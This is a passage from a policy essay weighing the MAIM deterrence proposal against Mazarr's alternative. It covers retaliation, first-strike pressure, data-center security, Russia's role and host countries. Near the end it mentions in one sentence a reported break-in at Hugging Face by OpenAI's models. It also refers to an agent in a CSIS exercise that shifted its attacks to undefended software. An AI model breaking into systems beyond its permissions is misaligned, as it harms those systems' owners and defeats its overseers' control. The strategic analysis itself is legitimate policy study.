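When neither country is protected, an attacker gains six months if the victim does nothing and no time if the victim hits back equally hard. Mutual vulnerability is therefore stable only if each country expects the other to retaliate. This complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state can stop a bid for dominance without retaliation, as they say, but something also has to deter states from sabotaging harmless projects just to catch up, and in this example only retaliation does.

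A state whose AI program is sabotaged should usually be able to retaliate. A nuclear first strike aims to destroy the weapons the victim would use to respond, whereas an attack on a data center doesn't disable the victim's hackers. Mutual vulnerability in AI therefore creates less pressure to strike first than mutual vulnerability in missiles would.

There are exceptions, and they may become more common. If a country's hackers rely on AI models that run in the targeted data center, the attack partly disarms them. An attacker can also lose access to a rival's network at any time, because the rival may find the intruder or replace the software. A government that took two years to get in and hears that the rival is about to rebuild its systems has to use its access or lose it. And the leading country might be close to an AI good enough to block any attack, in which case the follower would have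 to attack soon or lose the chance.

When both countries are protected against sabotage, neither gains much from attacking, but China remains seven months behind no matter what it does. If recursive self-improvement were about to widen that gap to several years, China would have to accept that or do something drastic.

One-sided protection looks worst in the table. If only the United States is protected, it ends up five months further ahead even when China retaliates. Two exposed countries are likely to go through a period like this before both are protected, because they will not finish their defenses at the same time. As American defenses improved, a Chinese attack would become less effective, so the best time for China to attack would be at the beginning. Mazarr's promises of restraint would be needed most in those years, before either side could rely on its defenses.

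A data center could be both hard to attack and open to inspectors, but neither proposal combines the two. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to be visible and exposed to attack, while Mazarr wants some of them hidden and hardened. With both defenses and inspections, rivals would have fewer false alarms and less to gain from a strike. They would also have less power to stop a project if an inspection found something frightening, which is presumably why supporters of MAIM would object.

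### Security that stops thieves

American companies want to keep their methods from competitors and their model weights from criminals, whether or not better security worries China. The network access that lets a spy copy a model often lets a saboteur alter it, so security against theft will also keep out many saboteurs. IAPS expects China and Russia to be tempted by both theft and sabotage.

A company might keep its secrets and still leave its project easy to stop, because an attacker could target the cooling or the power supply. That combination sounds like what Hendrycks wants.

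Good information security removes the quiet options first. Rivals could no longer degrade a training run in secret, and would be left with blackouts, damaged equipment and missiles, which are more likely to kill people and harder for the victim to ignore. A desperate government would go straight to these violent options, but one that was only somewhat worried might do nothing. Tighter security would also leave fewer intrusions for either side to misinterpret.

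Protecting some targets can also shift attacks to others. In the CSIS exercise, the agent adapted to the American defenses and attacked software that they did not cover. If developers defend their buildings well but the electricity grid remains weak, the grid will become a more attractive target for saboteurs, and attacking it will do more harm to civilians.

A state that could not sabotage a data center through its network might still attack it physically, and physical defenses also have limits. After the Iranian strikes, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for the Biden administration, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, drone jamming and air defenses among the options, but warns that they may not reliably stop long attacks by swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply.

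### Russia and other outsiders

Most of these arguments treat the race as a contest between two countries. But the TIME article on MAIM names Vladimir Putin alongside Xi Jinping as a leader who might threaten sabotage, and Russia does not fit the table above because it has no frontier AI project worth attacking. If Russian hackers delayed an American developer by six months, the United States could not restore the balance by doing the same to Russia. It would have to attack something else, perhaps the power grid, so the dispute would start at a higher level of escalation.

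Russia also makes it harder to know whom to blame. Suppose China would gain 10 units from sabotaging an American project and lose 30 from American retaliation. China is deterred if it sees a greater than one-in-three chance of being identified and punished. The more plausible a suspect Russia is, the more likely China is to think it can avoid punishment. Russia could also attack during a quarrel between the United States and China and let them blame each other.

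Mazarr's argument is stronger here. If the United States and China agreed to leave their data centers exposed, the centers would be vulnerable to everyone, including governments outside the agreement, whereas good defenses work against any attacker.

Hendrycks and Khoja see a danger in too little vulnerability, because a country such as Russia might start a preventive war if it could no longer disrupt or steal its rivals' models. Their argument is uncomfortable because it implies that American companies should stay open to Russian sabotage to make war less likely. It is also less convincing if James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from conquest. Russia has thousands of them, and a war with the United States would endanger the security it was trying to protect. Russia's leaders might not share Fearon's confidence, though.

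Sabotage could draw in countries that host data centers, even if they want nothing from the AI race. The Trump administration agreed in 2025 to build large AI sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An attack on American AI in Abu Dhabi would also be an attack on the Emirates. Brookings warns that the United States may take on new commitments to defend training clusters abroad if those that are slow to replace become concentrated there. Iran has already hit several data centers in the region, and such commitments would oblige the United States to fight if those it had promised to defend were attacked.

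### Would the race be as dangerous without MAIM?

Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They write that if states are rational and do not cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable".

The word "unavoidable" is too strong, because Burdette and Demelash at RAND judged a preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms. Still, much of the reply holds up. A government that feared an American superintelligence would fear it with or without a doctrine, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not depend on one.

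Other dangers do grow as more states prepare for sabotage, whether or not there is a race. A state that wants a credible threat has to have hackers break into the networks of its rival's laboratories and power companies years ahead, and the rival may find them and misread their purpose. The state will then feel some pressure to use that access before losing it. Data centers left exposed for the sake of stability with China are also exposed to Russia.

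States could adopt some parts of the proposal without the others. Inspections, talks about red lines, and building data centers away from cities would make a war less likely even if nobody prepared an attack.
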